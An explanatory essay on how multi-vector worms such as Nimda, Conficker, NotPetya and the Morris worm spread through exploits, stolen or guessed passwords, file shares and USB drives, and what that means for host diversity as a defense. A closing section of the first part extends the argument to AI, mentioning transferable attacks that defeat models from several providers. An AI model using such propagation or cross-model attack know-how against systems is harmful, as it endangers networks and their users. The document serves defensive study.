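# Multi-vector worms and the limits of host diversity as a defense

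## What is a multi-vector worm, and what is host diversity meant to prevent?

A worm is a computer program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, usually without anyone's help. A multi-vector worm carries two or more ways of getting into a machine and needs only one to succeed on each machine it targets. Host diversity is a proposed defense against worms. If the machines on a network differ in operating system, applications, version or memory layout, a method that breaks into one should fail on others. Nimda (2001), Conficker (2008) and NotPetya (2017) each carried several methods, and their histories are the best available test of that defense.

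### The terms, in one small office

An example office has ten computers: six Windows PCs, a Windows server, two Macs, and a Linux server that runs the firm's website. The Windows server holds a file share, a folder that people at the other machines can open over the network as if it were on their own disks. Staff sign in with credentials, which are passwords, login tokens or keys that a machine accepts as proof of identity.

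The software on all ten machines contains flaws, and some let an outsider take control. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a particular flaw. A patch is a change to installed software that can repair a flaw. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) notes that risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it. Attackers sometimes find a flaw before anyone else knows of it. An attack that uses such a flaw is called a zero-day attack, and no machine has been patched against it.

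A vector is a way for a worm to get from one machine to another. It can be an exploit, a guessed password, an email attachment that somebody opens, or an infected file that the worm leaves in a file share for a colleague to click on. The engineering association IEEE lists network services, operating system components, applications and user authentication as the places where worms get in. A stolen password lets a worm in through user authentication, even if the software has no flaws.

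Unlike a virus, which must attach itself to another program or file, a worm is complete in itself. Writers on diversity often ignore this distinction, and several call Nimda a virus. A bulletin on the mailing list Information Security News distinguishes worms that attack network services from worms that email themselves out. A multi-vector worm can spread in both ways.

Suppose a worm with a single exploit, for a flaw in Windows, gets into the office. If the firm had bought ten identical Windows machines, the worm could infect all ten, with each newly infected machine joining the attack on the rest. In this office it can infect at most seven. The Macs and the web server don't have the flaw, so the website and the two Macs would keep working.

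### The argument for diversity

In computing, a monoculture is a population of machines that mostly run the same software and so share its flaws. The term comes from farming, where it means land planted with one crop. The security specialist Dan Geer thinks that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest probably introduced it to computing in 1997. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) started a public dispute by using the idea to criticize Microsoft, whose Windows system ran on most desktop computers. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), the seven co-authors argued that only a move away from the Windows monoculture could prevent "massive, cascading failures".

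The argument for host diversity centers on the cascade, in which each computer that is attacked becomes an attacker. Geer (2003) wrote in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* that attacks spread most easily when all platforms are exactly alike, because the attacking program only has to find the next machine. A second, identical file server protects against a failed disk, but a worm that can infect the first server can also infect the second. In *A Rubicon*, Geer generalizes that redundancy reduces the risk from random faults but increases the risk from deliberate opponents, because it copies the weakness along with the function. Against such opponents he asks for "diversity of mechanism", meaning other ways to do the same job that do not fail in the same way.

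In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer also calculated how small a risk per machine is enough to make a cascade likely. Suppose each of *y* machines has an independent chance *x* of catching an infection from outside, and that any infection then spreads to all the others. The chance of at least one outside infection, and so of losing every machine, is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. A firm with 5,000 machines has an even chance of losing them all when the risk to each is only about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. For the ten-machine office, the risk to each would have to be 6.7%. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which diversity is meant to make false. A mixed network may be no less likely to suffer a first infection, but that infection no longer brings down the rest.

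In a debate with Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, argued that machines form a monoculture once they share "a critical threshold of common vulnerability", even if they are not identical. He added that people may notice the threshold only after they have crossed it. He was answering an objection from Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, that no two Windows machines are really the same because their settings, patch levels, firewall rules and antivirus files differ. Geer later cited work by Sean Gorman that found a sharp deterioration once a single platform reached 43% of the communicating machines. Geer also argued in the debate that attackers in a monoculture need to know only one target well, while in a mixed population they would need far more skill to keep the same level of access, and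 fewer of them would have it.

*Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports that Charney replied with the example of the Slammer worm of 2003. Slammer infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic measurably slowed the network. Charney argued that if so few machines can do this, the world would have to diversify "not into two but into millions". This is a fair point about worms that do harm by flooding a network, but it is weaker for worms that harm the machines they infect, for example by destroying files, because that damage grows with the number of machines infected.

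Schneier (2010), one of the seven co-authors, later accepted much of Ranum's point in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, though he still called monoculture dangerous. He noted that the Storm worm had infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. He added that diversity takes money and expertise, and that two systems run by people who know neither well may be less safe than one run by experts. He also argued that a mixed network is less secure than a uniform one because it is open to attacks on any of its components. That is true if the owner most fears a single break-in, for example because any machine in the office can reveal the client list, since three operating systems give an intruder three sets of flaws to try. But a mixed network helps prevent the loss of every machine at once, which is the threat the case for host diversity has always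 rested on.

### Four kinds of difference

Ranum's list of differences mixes things that stop a worm in quite different ways, and the argument is easier to judge with them apart.

Geer and his co-authors were thinking mainly of differences in operating system. Windows, macOS and Linux consist largely of different code, so an exploit for a flaw in one normally doesn't work on the others. Geer's favorite example was the audience at a security conference, where he estimated that about 30% of the laptops were Macs and 35% ran Linux, so no system exceeded Gorman's 43%. He put the chance of a cascade among those laptops at about zero.

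Computers with different operating systems can still share a vulnerable application. A word processor or browser sold for both Windows and the Mac can have the same flaw on both. Conversely, two Windows servers may run different web server programs, so an exploit for one program would not work on the other. Products from different suppliers can also share underlying components. Geer told his 2004 audience that the flaws found the year before in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, came from a single compiler that virtually every supplier used, so buyers who chose different brands still got the same flaw. Coffee (2006), in *Theres More than One Monoculture*, suggested that a dominant operating system may be the least dangerous kind of monoculture.

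Machines that run the same software can still differ in version and patch level. This diversity is unplanned and arises because some machines get their patches late. Souppaya and Scarfone mention owners who must first test a patch or wait for a scheduled outage, and products so old that the vendor will never issue one. Geer cited a finding by the scanning company Qualys that patching follows a half-life, with half of the remaining unpatched machines repaired in each successive period. One half-life after a patch appears, three or four of the office's seven Windows machines would still lack it, and after three half-lives about one would. The patch protects the machines that have it, but there is no such protection before the patch exists, and machines that never receive it stay vulnerable for as long as they remain in use.

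The fourth kind, address space layout randomization, is automatic. Many exploits corrupt a program's memory so that the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose, which requires the attacker to know what is stored there. Randomization changes the positions of the program's main memory areas (the heap, the stack and the shared libraries), so an address that works on one machine probably won't work on another. The flaw remains, but an exploit that uses the wrong address fails, often just crashing the program. *Software Diversity* (Baudry, 2018) traces the technique to a Linux patch from 2000 and notes that all the main operating systems now include it. When Microsoft announced it for Windows Vista in 2006, eWeek described it as diversity within a single operating system, and Geer spoke of "total vindication".

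However, Evans (2005) pointed out that randomization and other techniques that vary programs automatically work only while the attacker does not know the key that controls the variation, and that a determined attacker may be able to work it out. Like the other three kinds of difference, randomization defends against exploits but does not stop a worm that signs in with a valid password.

### The objection

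The worm described so far has only one way into the office's computers. It could instead have three: an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched last month, an exploit for an old version of a word processor, and an administrator's password that the firm has used in more than one place.

| Machines | Windows flaw | Word-processor flaw | Reused password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three PCs and the Windows server | open | closed | closed |
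| Two PCs and both Macs | closed | open | closed |
| One PC and the Linux web server | closed | closed | open |

No vector reaches more than four machines, so a worm that carried only one would leave most of the office working. A worm that carries all three reaches all ten. The reachable share, the fraction of machines that at least one of the attacker's vectors can infect, rises from at most 40% to 100%, although the office is as diverse as before. The example is contrived. Real vectors overlap, some machines escape all of them, and a worm that gets into a Mac or a Linux server also needs a copy of itself that can run there. But the example shows that protection depends on whether the attacker's vectors together cover the machines, and not only on how many differences there are between them.

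Geer anticipated this but drew the opposite lesson. In 2003 he warned of "the next Nimda, with its multi-vector propagation", and concluded that platform diversity was the only answer. The following year he described a virus that could exploit ten weaknesses, spreading through machines that each had only one of them. It installed the same back door on all of them, so the attacker could return with a single tool. The attack had turned a mixed population into a monoculture, which Geer took as further proof that sameness is the danger. But the virus had already infected machines that did not share a flaw, and diversity was supposed to prevent that.

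The same problem applies to his conference audience. A worm with one exploit for the Mac and another for Linux could in principle reach 65% of those laptops, well above the 43% at which Gorman saw trouble begin, even though neither system comes near that figure alone. Gorman's threshold was for a single platform, so applying it to two combined is a guess. This leaves Geer's claim about skill, which is that someone has to find or buy the second exploit, and the third. How much protection that gives depends on how hard or expensive it is to get another exploit, and on whether the attacker could use a password instead.

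The same argument has since been made about artificial intelligence. Geer (2024) wrote *It Is Time to Act* in July 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled millions of Windows computers. He cited ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in 60 days, as an example of how fast new technology now creates correlated risk. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns of "monoculture collapse" in systems of several AI agents built on one underlying model, where the agents may agree only because they share a blind spot. Provider diversity, the use of models from several companies, is an obvious remedy, but competing products can have the same weakness even without a common supplier. Geer's example was Meltdown and Spectre, hardware flaws found in the chips of competing manufacturers, which he attributed to similar designs evolving under similar pressures. AI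 models from different companies may also have come to resemble one another, and researchers already know of transferable attacks, which are inputs made to defeat one model that also defeat others.

Two questions remain. The first is which of the four kinds of difference multi-vector worms overcame, and how much protection was left. The second is whether attacks that work on many AI models would defeat the use of several providers, and if so, whether they would do it the same way the worms did.

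## How did Nimda, Conficker and NotPetya reach machines that one flaw could not?

Nimda, Conficker and NotPetya infected only machines that ran Windows. They overcame smaller differences among those machines: between office PCs and servers, between old and new versions of Windows, and between machines with and without the latest patch. Each worm had another vector that could infect machines its main exploit could not.

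### Nimda: from office PC to web server and back

Nimda appeared on September 18, 2001. The same day CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that warns the public about attacks, described it in *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) as a single worm with five vectors. Many observers had at first thought that an email virus and a separate worm that attacked web servers had begun spreading at the same time.

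Nimda reached ordinary office PCs by email. The message looked empty but carried a program, readme.exe, labeled as a sound file. Some mail programs used Internet Explorer to display formatted messages. If the browser was version 5.5 with Service Pack 1, or almost any earlier version, it ran the program as soon as somebody opened or previewed the message. Because the flaw was in the browser, an unusual mail program gave no protection if it used Internet Explorer this way. Repairing the browser stopped the program from running automatically, but a user could still start the worm by clicking on the attachment.

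Nimda could not easily reach web servers by email, since people don't normally read their mail on them, so it used an exploit instead. Each infected PC scanned for machines that ran IIS, Microsoft's web server program, and still had a "directory traversal" flaw. The flaw let an outsider run commands on the server by requesting a web address that led out of the folder of public pages and into the Windows folders.

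According to CERT/CC, about half of the addresses that Nimda tried had the same first two numbers as the infected machine's own address, and another quarter had the same first number. Only 65,536 of the roughly 4.3 billion internet addresses share any given first two numbers, so each attempt was some 33,000 times as likely to hit a particular machine in that group as a random attempt would have been. Scanning nearby addresses helped Nimda reach servers behind a firewall. In its revised advisory, CERT/CC (2001) recommended that networks block outside web requests to any server that did not serve the public. Such a block stops attacks from infected machines elsewhere on the internet, but not from a PC behind the same firewall that Nimda had infected by email.

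The back doors gave Nimda a second way into servers. Two earlier worms, Code Red II and sadmind/IIS, had left a program called root.exe on the servers they infected, which let anyone run commands on them. Nimda tried this program before it tried the directory traversal flaw. In the log of a typical attack, the first four requests are attempts to use the Code Red II back door. Patching IIS did not remove root.exe, so Nimda could still infect a server whose owner had patched it after Code Red II but had not cleaned it. CERT/CC considered erasing the drive and reinstalling everything the only safe way to recover.

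From the server, the worm spread back to PCs. It added a line of JavaScript, the language that browsers run inside web pages, to every page it found, and that line made visitors' browsers fetch a copy of the worm. eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths* (2001) called this Nimda's most dangerous method, because versions of Internet Explorer before 5.5 Service Pack 2 downloaded and ran the file automatically. The people it reached had no connection to the first victim except that they had visited its website. Their PCs then sent the email to everyone in their address books and started scanning for servers.

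The fifth vector was file shares. Nimda copied itself into every folder that the user of an infected PC could write to, including folders on other machines. A colleague who later selected one of these files in Windows Explorer, with the preview option on, could infect a second PC. The machine that held the folder did not need to have a flaw or become infected itself. In the example office, a fully patched Windows server could still have passed Nimda from the first PC to the other five. The firm's website ran on Linux and had no IIS flaw to exploit, but the worm could have spread through the rest of the office without it.

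CERT/CC added in its revised advisory that Nimda replaced programs on an infected machine with copies that ran the worm first and then the original program, and that it repeated its mailing every ten days. A single overlooked infected PC could therefore send another round of email.

Estimates of Nimda's size are early and rough. At the end of the first week, eWeek reported an estimate from the antivirus company Trend Micro of about 180,000 infected machines, mostly in the United States. Network Associates, another security company, forecast that the worm could eventually infect 2 million machines and cost more than $500 million to clean up, but eWeek noted in the same article that most security companies thought the spread had already leveled off. Trend Micro's figure is the better one to use, as a count of the first few days.

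### Conficker A and B

Conficker comes closest to an experiment on the value of extra vectors, because its first version had one and its second version had three.

Both versions used a flaw in the Windows Server service, which shares files and printers over a network. The flaw is usually called MS08-067, after the security bulletin Microsoft released with the patch on October 23, 2008. *MS08-067*, a retrospective on Microsoft's response by Mador, Childs and Misner, reports that 409 million systems received the patch in the first week, more than three times as many as for the patch against the Zotob worm three years earlier. Conficker A started spreading on November 21, four weeks after the patch.

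A machine with the patch was safe from Conficker A, which had no other way in. Mador and colleagues describe its success rate as "fairly low", and Microsoft says in volume 12 of its *Security Intelligence Report* that most machines already had the patch. The worm still spread widely, because the unpatched minority of the world's Windows machines was very large. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, tracked scanning with a large block of almost unused internet addresses, where nearly all arriving traffic comes from machines looking for victims. Before November 21, no more than 3,222 source addresses an hour had scanned for the Windows file-sharing service. By early evening that day, in Universal Time, the number was 114,911.

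Regional figures suggest how much patching mattered. Mador and colleagues put the update's installation rate at about 70% in North America and 35% in Greater China, where users had reacted badly to a Microsoft antipiracy program a few days earlier. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, traced about a million addresses infected with Conficker A to China and 95,000 to the United States. They too link the heaviest infections to pirated copies of Windows, whose owners rarely install patches. They also mention an outbreak in a Sheffield hospital and suggest that even careful organizations may deliberately give up automatic updates to keep their systems stable.

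Conficker B appeared at the end of December with two additional vectors. The first was password guessing. The worm tried more than 240 common passwords on other machines' administrative shares, which are hidden Windows file shares that give administrators access to the disk over the network. If a password worked, the worm copied itself to the machine and started the copy. It could also use the credentials of whoever had signed in to the infected machine, and both methods worked on patched machines.

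The second new vector was the USB drive. Conficker B copied itself to any removable drive along with a file for Autorun, a Windows feature that can start a program when somebody inserts a drive. The menu entry that launched the worm read "Open folder to view files", so users thought they were only opening the drive. This method could infect a patched PC, or one with no network connection to an infected machine. If the example office had patched all seven of its Windows machines, Conficker A could not have infected any of them, but Conficker B could still have entered on an employee's USB stick and then spread to every Windows machine whose administrator password was "admin123".

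Every day, each infected machine computed a list of 250 web addresses to check for new instructions, and the two versions computed different lists. To measure each version, Porras and colleagues worked out the lists in advance, registered some of the addresses and counted the machines that contacted them.

| | Conficker A | Conficker B |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | November 21, 2008 | about December 29–31, 2008 |
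| Vectors | MS08-067 flaw | MS08-067 flaw, passwords, USB drives |
| Addresses seen by late January 2009 | 4.7 million | 6.7 million |
| Estimated active addresses, early February | under 1 million | under 3 million |

Conficker B overtook Conficker A in about a month, although A had a head start of more than five weeks. Porras and colleagues think that the password and USB vectors "might have largely contributed" to this. Scanning traffic at their monitoring site had been nearly steady through the day before B appeared, but afterward it rose and fell strongly over each 24 hours. They attributed this change to vectors that depend on human action, such as plugging in a USB drive.

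Their caution is justified, because the versions differed in other ways. Conficker A avoided Ukrainian addresses and shut itself down on machines with a Ukrainian keyboard, while B did neither. However, Russia and Ukraine together accounted for only about 540,000 of the B addresses, too few to explain a gap of two million. Conficker B also shut down a list of antivirus products, which would have helped it survive on machines where A could not. The comparison supports the claim that the extra vectors helped, but it doesn't show by how much.

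Counting machines is harder than counting addresses, since one PC may use several addresses over a week and many PCs may share one. Aben compared two counts from January 25, 2009. Logs of infected machines requesting instructions contained 1.51 million addresses, and the network telescope recorded 1.27 million addresses scanning, with 580,722 appearing in both. If each method had missed machines independently of the other, the usual capture-recapture calculation (1.51 × 1.27 ÷ 0.58) would put the total at about 3.3 million. That assumption is doubtful, because some machines were probably invisible to both methods and some of the scanning had nothing to do with Conficker, but the result fits the estimates of Porras and colleagues.

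The Conficker Working Group, the industry alliance that fought the worm, estimated that Conficker infected seven million computers at its peak, a figure Microsoft cites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Confound it! Conficker continues to infect 1.7 million computers* mentions estimates as high as 15 million. Seven million is the safer figure because Porras and colleagues thought that press figures from early 2009 were most likely too high.

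### What Microsoft counted in 2012

The best-known figures on Conficker's vectors come from Microsoft (2012), which announced that spring that 92% of Conficker infections in organizations resulted from weak or stolen passwords and 8% from flaws for which a patch existed. If this described the whole outbreak, the exploit would have been almost irrelevant, and so would every kind of diversity that defends against exploits.

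The data are narrower than the announcement. Microsoft's analysts looked at three weeks of reports from computers that ran its security software and whose owners had agreed to send data. The report gives no dates for this period, except that it followed a February 2011 update that restricted Autorun. The patch for MS08-067 was by then more than two years old, and it was three and a half years old when Microsoft published the result. The report and Microsoft's accompanying blog post label the business figures as "blocked" infection attempts, but the press release called them infections, and Dark Reading (2012) repeated the error.

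The analysts inferred the vector from different kinds of traces on the machine. For password attacks, they counted machines with the scheduled task that a successful attack leaves behind to reinfect the machine at regular intervals. They recognized the exploit by a call that the worm makes to Windows immediately after breaking in, which is when antivirus software blocks the rest of its code. For Autorun, they counted the worm's file wherever it turned up, including on versions of Windows where it could do nothing. The percentages therefore include both successful break-ins and attempts that could not have succeeded.

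The figures for business and home computers look quite different:

| Windows version | Business: passwords | Business: flaw | Home: passwords | Home: flaw | Home: Autorun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | 88% | 12% | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Windows Server 2003 | 91% | 9% | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Windows Vista | 100% | none | 77% | none | 23% |
| Windows 7 | 100% | none | 85% | none | 15% |

The flaw was still the most common vector on home computers with Windows XP. Across all incidents, at home and at work, passwords accounted for 60%, the flaw for 20% and Autorun for 6%. The other 15% were infections already present when the owner installed the antivirus software, so nobody knows how they began. Without them, the share of passwords is about 70%. That share is probably higher on business networks because their machines accept one another's logins and IT departments install patches more reliably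 than people do at home.

The two rows that show no use of the flaw do so for different reasons. Windows 7 never had the flaw, while on Windows Vista, which did, a network filter in Microsoft's security software stopped the exploit before it could leave the trace that the analysts were counting. The 100% for Vista partly reflects how well the filter worked, because the sample did not include Vista machines without it.

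None of this shows how Conficker spread in the winter of 2008. The worm had no password vector for its first five weeks, and Aben also found direct evidence of the exploit's role from the first day. Because of an error in its random number generator, Conficker's random scan could reach only a quarter of all internet addresses. About a quarter of machines infected in some other way should have had addresses in that range, as about a quarter of scanning machines did before the outbreak. In the early hours of November 21, more than 70% of newly scanning machines had addresses in the range. Most of the new victims were where the exploit could reach them, so the worm probably infected them that way.

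The ratio also changes over time, even if the worm does not. A patch permanently protects a machine from the exploit, while a weak password stays weak until somebody changes it. Suppose that passwords and the flaw accounted for equal numbers of attacks at the start of 2009, and that the number of unpatched machines then kept halving, as in the half-life that Geer cited, while the number of weak passwords stayed the same. After three and a half halvings, the split would be 92 to 8. This is only an illustration, because the real starting ratio is unknown, but it shows that the 2012 figure is compatible with an outbreak in which the exploit at first accounted for half the attacks.

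The figure is instead good evidence of what lets a worm persist in a business network once most machines have the patch. Microsoft's software still detected Conficker on 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011, nearly three years after the last of the vectors described here appeared. The worm got in with passwords such as "admin", "test" and "12345". Dark Reading described a second route that did not need a weak password: when an administrator signed in to an infected PC to clean it, the worm would use that login to get into other machines.

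### NotPetya: one unpatched machine is enough

NotPetya did not wait for somebody to choose a weak password. It collected strong ones from the machines it had infected.

NotPetya began to spread on June 27, 2017, through M.E.Doc, a trusted Ukrainian program for tax accounting that many firms in the country used. Microsoft (2017) found that the program's own updater had started the malware on customers' machines at about 10:30 GMT that day. This vector used no Windows flaw or password, so it could infect even a fully patched PC behind a firewall. But the PC had to have M.E.Doc installed, which limited the vector almost entirely to firms that did business in Ukraine.

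NotPetya had two ways to spread from an infected machine. The first used EternalBlue and EternalRomance, two exploits that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. They targeted flaws in an old version of the Windows file-sharing protocol, and Microsoft had patched both flaws on March 14, fifteen weeks before the outbreak. The second was to sign in to other machines with the credentials of recent users, which a tool inside the worm read from the infected machine's memory. The worm then copied itself to those machines' administrative shares and started the copies with PsExec or WMIC, two tools that administrators use to run programs on remote computers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Petya?* (2017) pointed out that techniques of the second type don't require any vulnerability.

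Together, the two methods could turn a single missing patch into the loss of a network. Suppose that the example office has patched every Windows machine except one PC, and that an administrator signed in to that PC earlier to install a printer. NotPetya uses EternalBlue to get into the PC with the highest level of privilege, which lets it read the administrator's credentials from memory. The exploit fails on the patched Windows server and the other PCs, but they accept the administrator's credentials. Microsoft noted that people often use accounts with administrator rights on many machines, so stolen credentials usually give the worm the same access on all of them.

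After NotPetya, a client of the security firm NCC Group realized that its confidence in its defenses rested on assumptions, so it asked the firm for a harmless copy of the worm to test them. Brough's *EternalGlue revisited* describes the test. The testers released the copy with low privileges on one machine in an engineering network that they had cut off from the rest of the company. It found three unpatched machines and took full control of them. Within ten minutes it had used stolen credentials to spread through the department, and two minutes later it infected the domain controller, the server that manages logins for the whole network. When the client stopped the test after 45 minutes, the copy was on all 107 machines.

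With the exploit alone, the copy would have infected three machines besides the one where it started, or less than 4% of the network. It used credentials to infect the other hundred or so, so the company's patches protected almost none of its machines even though they blocked the exploit on nearly all of them.

The second test, on the company's main network, went less smoothly. The testers first had to alter the program to evade the company's antivirus software. The program then took half an hour to find an unpatched computer, in Switzerland, and a security setting held it back. A misconfigured software development network finally let it spread, and it compromised more than 200 machines in 15 minutes. Settings that restrict logins can evidently slow such a worm considerably, but here one misconfigured part of the network was enough to defeat them.

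NotPetya also got around differences in memory layout because it could spread with stolen logins, which work regardless of layout. The EternalBlue exploit, which it also used, depends on an area of memory that Windows kept at a fixed address in versions up to 8.1. Windows 10 closed this gap with several protections, including kernel address randomization, and Microsoft states that Windows 10 was not at risk from WannaCry, a worm that used the same exploit a month before NotPetya.

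### Which came first, the passwords or the exploits?

Microsoft's own accounts of NotPetya disagree on whether the worm tried stolen credentials or exploits first. In an October 2017 analysis of the worm's network behavior, Microsoft security researcher Gofman labels the exploits "optional" and writes that the worm used one only if credentials had failed on a target. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017), from the first days of the outbreak, says that the worm tried exploits first and used stolen credentials if they did not work. The company's technical report of June 27 describes both methods without giving an order.

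An independent experiment supports the October version. In *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, Nguyen, Alain and colleagues released NotPetya on a closed network of 50 Windows 7 virtual machines, all vulnerable to EternalBlue. The worm went through the network's addresses one by one, at about three seconds each, and tried the credentials it had collected on the first machine, but none worked. It then waited about five minutes before first using EternalBlue. It infected the second machine more than 20 minutes after the first, but then took only about five seconds per machine, and on average it had infected all 50 after 24 minutes. Gofman's later and more detailed account deserves more weight than the June update, which came from a team that was still investigating and was mainly urging customers to install the patch.

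The order in which the worm tries its methods does not change which machines it can reach, since only one method has to succeed, but it does affect how people interpret the results. If the worm tries credentials first, every machine open to both methods counts as a password infection, and the exploit looks less important than it was. Some infected machines did not use the exploits. Microsoft found that NotPetya checked which programs were running and skipped the exploits if it recognized certain ones, so it could spread from that machine only with credentials.

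In the laboratory experiment, every machine lacked the patch and no password worked, and the worm infected all of them through the exploit. Almost every machine in the company experiment had the patch, but the worm used passwords to infect nearly all of them. Fixing only one of the two problems did not protect either network. Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, warned during the outbreak that patching alone would not stop the worm.

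However, the company test may overstate how fast the real NotPetya spread. Gofman's laboratory tests indicated that the worm used only two accounts from each infected machine: the one it was running under and that of the last other user whose credentials were in memory. If neither account had rights on other machines, the worm could not use the stolen logins to spread, as Nguyen and colleagues saw. A copy that tried every credential it found would spread more easily.

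### How large was NotPetya?

Microsoft's first report counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that had "encountered the threat", and infections in another 64 countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* later gave the company's total as fewer than 20,000 machines, more than 70% of them in Ukraine and most running Windows 7. That is far fewer than the millions that Conficker infected. Symantec's researchers, whom eWeek quoted on the second day, said the spread was limited because the worm searched mainly for machines on the local network instead of across the internet, and because most computers already had the patch.

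Brough puts the worldwide cost of the damage at more than $10 billion, or over half a million dollars for each of 20,000 machines. That is hard to believe even for a worm that destroyed data beyond recovery. Microsoft's count covers only the machines that reported to Microsoft, and it must be far too low, since the shipping company Maersk alone later reported reinstalling 45,000 PCs. Much of the cost came from business that stopped while the computers were down. MITRE ATT&CK's *NotPetya* (2019), an entry in a public catalog of attack methods, records that the worm halted factories that made vaccines. No reliable count of infected machines exists, but tens of thousands is a reasonable minimum.

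NotPetya infected only a tiny fraction of the world's machines, far fewer than Conficker, but unlike Conficker it ruined the machines it reached. It could disable nearly all the machines of a single organization, which is the kind of loss that host diversity is meant to prevent.

### What each vector added

None of the three worms needed a zero-day exploit. Patches for the flaws that Nimda used had been available for months, according to eWeek, and Conficker and NotPetya appeared four and fifteen weeks, respectively, after the patches for theirs. The main protection against the exploits was therefore that some machines had been patched. The worms' other vectors got past this protection by using things that a patch does not change, such as a shared folder, a guessable password or an administrator's login.

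| Worm | Vector | Weakness used | Machines reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimda | Email | Internet Explorer flaw, or a user who opened the attachment | Office and home PCs, including those behind a firewall |
| Nimda | File shares | Folders that other users could write to, with file preview on | PCs of colleagues who used the same folders |
| Nimda | Infected web pages | Older versions of Internet Explorer that ran downloads automatically | Visitors' PCs, in other organizations and at home |
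| Nimda | IIS exploit | Unpatched directory traversal flaw | Web servers, where nobody opened email |
| Nimda | Back doors | Programs left by Code Red II and sadmind/IIS | Servers that their owners had not cleaned, even if patched since |
| Conficker A and B | MS08-067 exploit | Unpatched flaw in the Server service | Unpatched machines, mainly with Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003 |
| Conficker B | Passwords | Common passwords, or the login of the current user | Patched machines and newer Windows versions on the same network |
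| Conficker B | USB drives | Autorun and a misleading menu entry | PCs with no network connection to an infected machine |
| NotPetya | M.E.Doc update | Trust in a supplier's updates | PCs with the accounting program, patched or not |
| NotPetya | Stolen credentials with PsExec or WMIC | Logins in memory that worked on many machines | Patched machines on the same network, including Windows 10 |
| NotPetya | EternalBlue and EternalRomance | Unpatched flaws in file sharing | Unpatched machines that did not accept the stolen logins |

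## Have multi-vector worms crossed between different operating systems?

Every machine that Nimda, Conficker or NotPetya infected ran Windows. These worms only overcame differences between Windows machines, so their success doesn't show that mixing operating systems fails as a defense. In the example office, none of the three could have infected the Macs or the Linux web server.

To spread from one operating system to another, a worm needs a way into the second system and a copy of itself that can run there. Linux doesn't normally run Windows programs, and a program compiled for one type of processor won't run on another, even under the same operating system. Worm authors have been trying to meet both requirements since 1988.

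### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) describes it as an attack on one operating system and two machine architectures, with three vectors. The targets were VAX computers from Digital Equipment Corporation and Sun-3 workstations, running Berkeley Unix or close relatives such as Sun's SunOS.

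The Morris worm used the target's own software to get a copy that would run. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who helped analyze the worm at MIT, explain in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that every attack began by sending a short program as C source code. Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, counts 99 lines. The target machine then compiled this program for its own processor. The program fetched two precompiled versions of the worm's main part, one for the VAX and one for the Sun, and tried both without checking which type of machine it was on.

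The mail attack worked on both VAX and Sun computers because the same commands ran on both. It used sendmail, a program that handled email on many Unix machines. In debugging mode, sendmail accepted a message addressed to a program instead of a person, and ran that program on the text of the message. The worm put its commands in that text.

The attack on the finger server, which provides information about a machine's users, worked only on VAX machines with version 4.3 of Berkeley Unix. The worm sent the server more text than it had room for, and the excess overwrote nearby memory with a few instructions in the VAX's machine code, which a Sun processor can't run. Eichin and Rochlis point out that the worm could have tried a Sun version when the VAX version failed, but its author hadn't written one.

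The third vector was passwords, and it did not depend on the processor. On each infected machine the worm tried to guess users' passwords from their names, its own list of 432 words and the system's spelling dictionary of 24,474 words. It then signed in to other machines where the same people had accounts. It also tried machines that accepted logins from the infected one without a password.

A Sun workstation was therefore immune to the finger attack but open to the other two. At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm got into a Sun through a guest account with a weak password and a former staff member's account, then spread to every machine in the center. Another infected MIT machine had seemed safe because its mail program had debugging turned off, but the worm had come in through the finger server.

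| Machine | Mail attack | Finger attack | Passwords and trusted logins | Could the worm run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX with Berkeley Unix 4.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sun-3 with SunOS | yes | no | yes | yes |
| VAX with Ultrix | no | no | possible | possible |
| Other processor with Berkeley Unix | yes | no | yes | no |
| System V Unix without Berkeley's network programs | no | no | no | no |

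Ultrix was Digital's own version of Unix for the VAX, so the machines in the third row had the same processor as those in the first. They were protected because Digital shipped the current release with mail debugging turned off and without a finger server. System V was AT&T's version of Unix, and Seeley notes that the worm could not infect it unless the owner had added Berkeley network programs such as sendmail. Installing such programs could therefore remove the protection of running a different operating system.

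Machines with other processors escaped infection but still lost time trying to assemble a worm that could not run. Orman calls machines without a C compiler "dead ends" because the worm could not compile its first 99 lines there. Some sites had already put such machines between their own network and the internet.

Diversity most clearly helped people whose machines did not run Unix. On the morning after the outbreak, two students at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science powered off network equipment to stop the worm. After users of non-Unix machines complained, one of the two students and another graduate student switched the equipment back on and disconnected only the Unix machines, so part of the laboratory could go back to work while the rest was still infected. Geer and his co-authors later promised this kind of partial survival from a mixed network.

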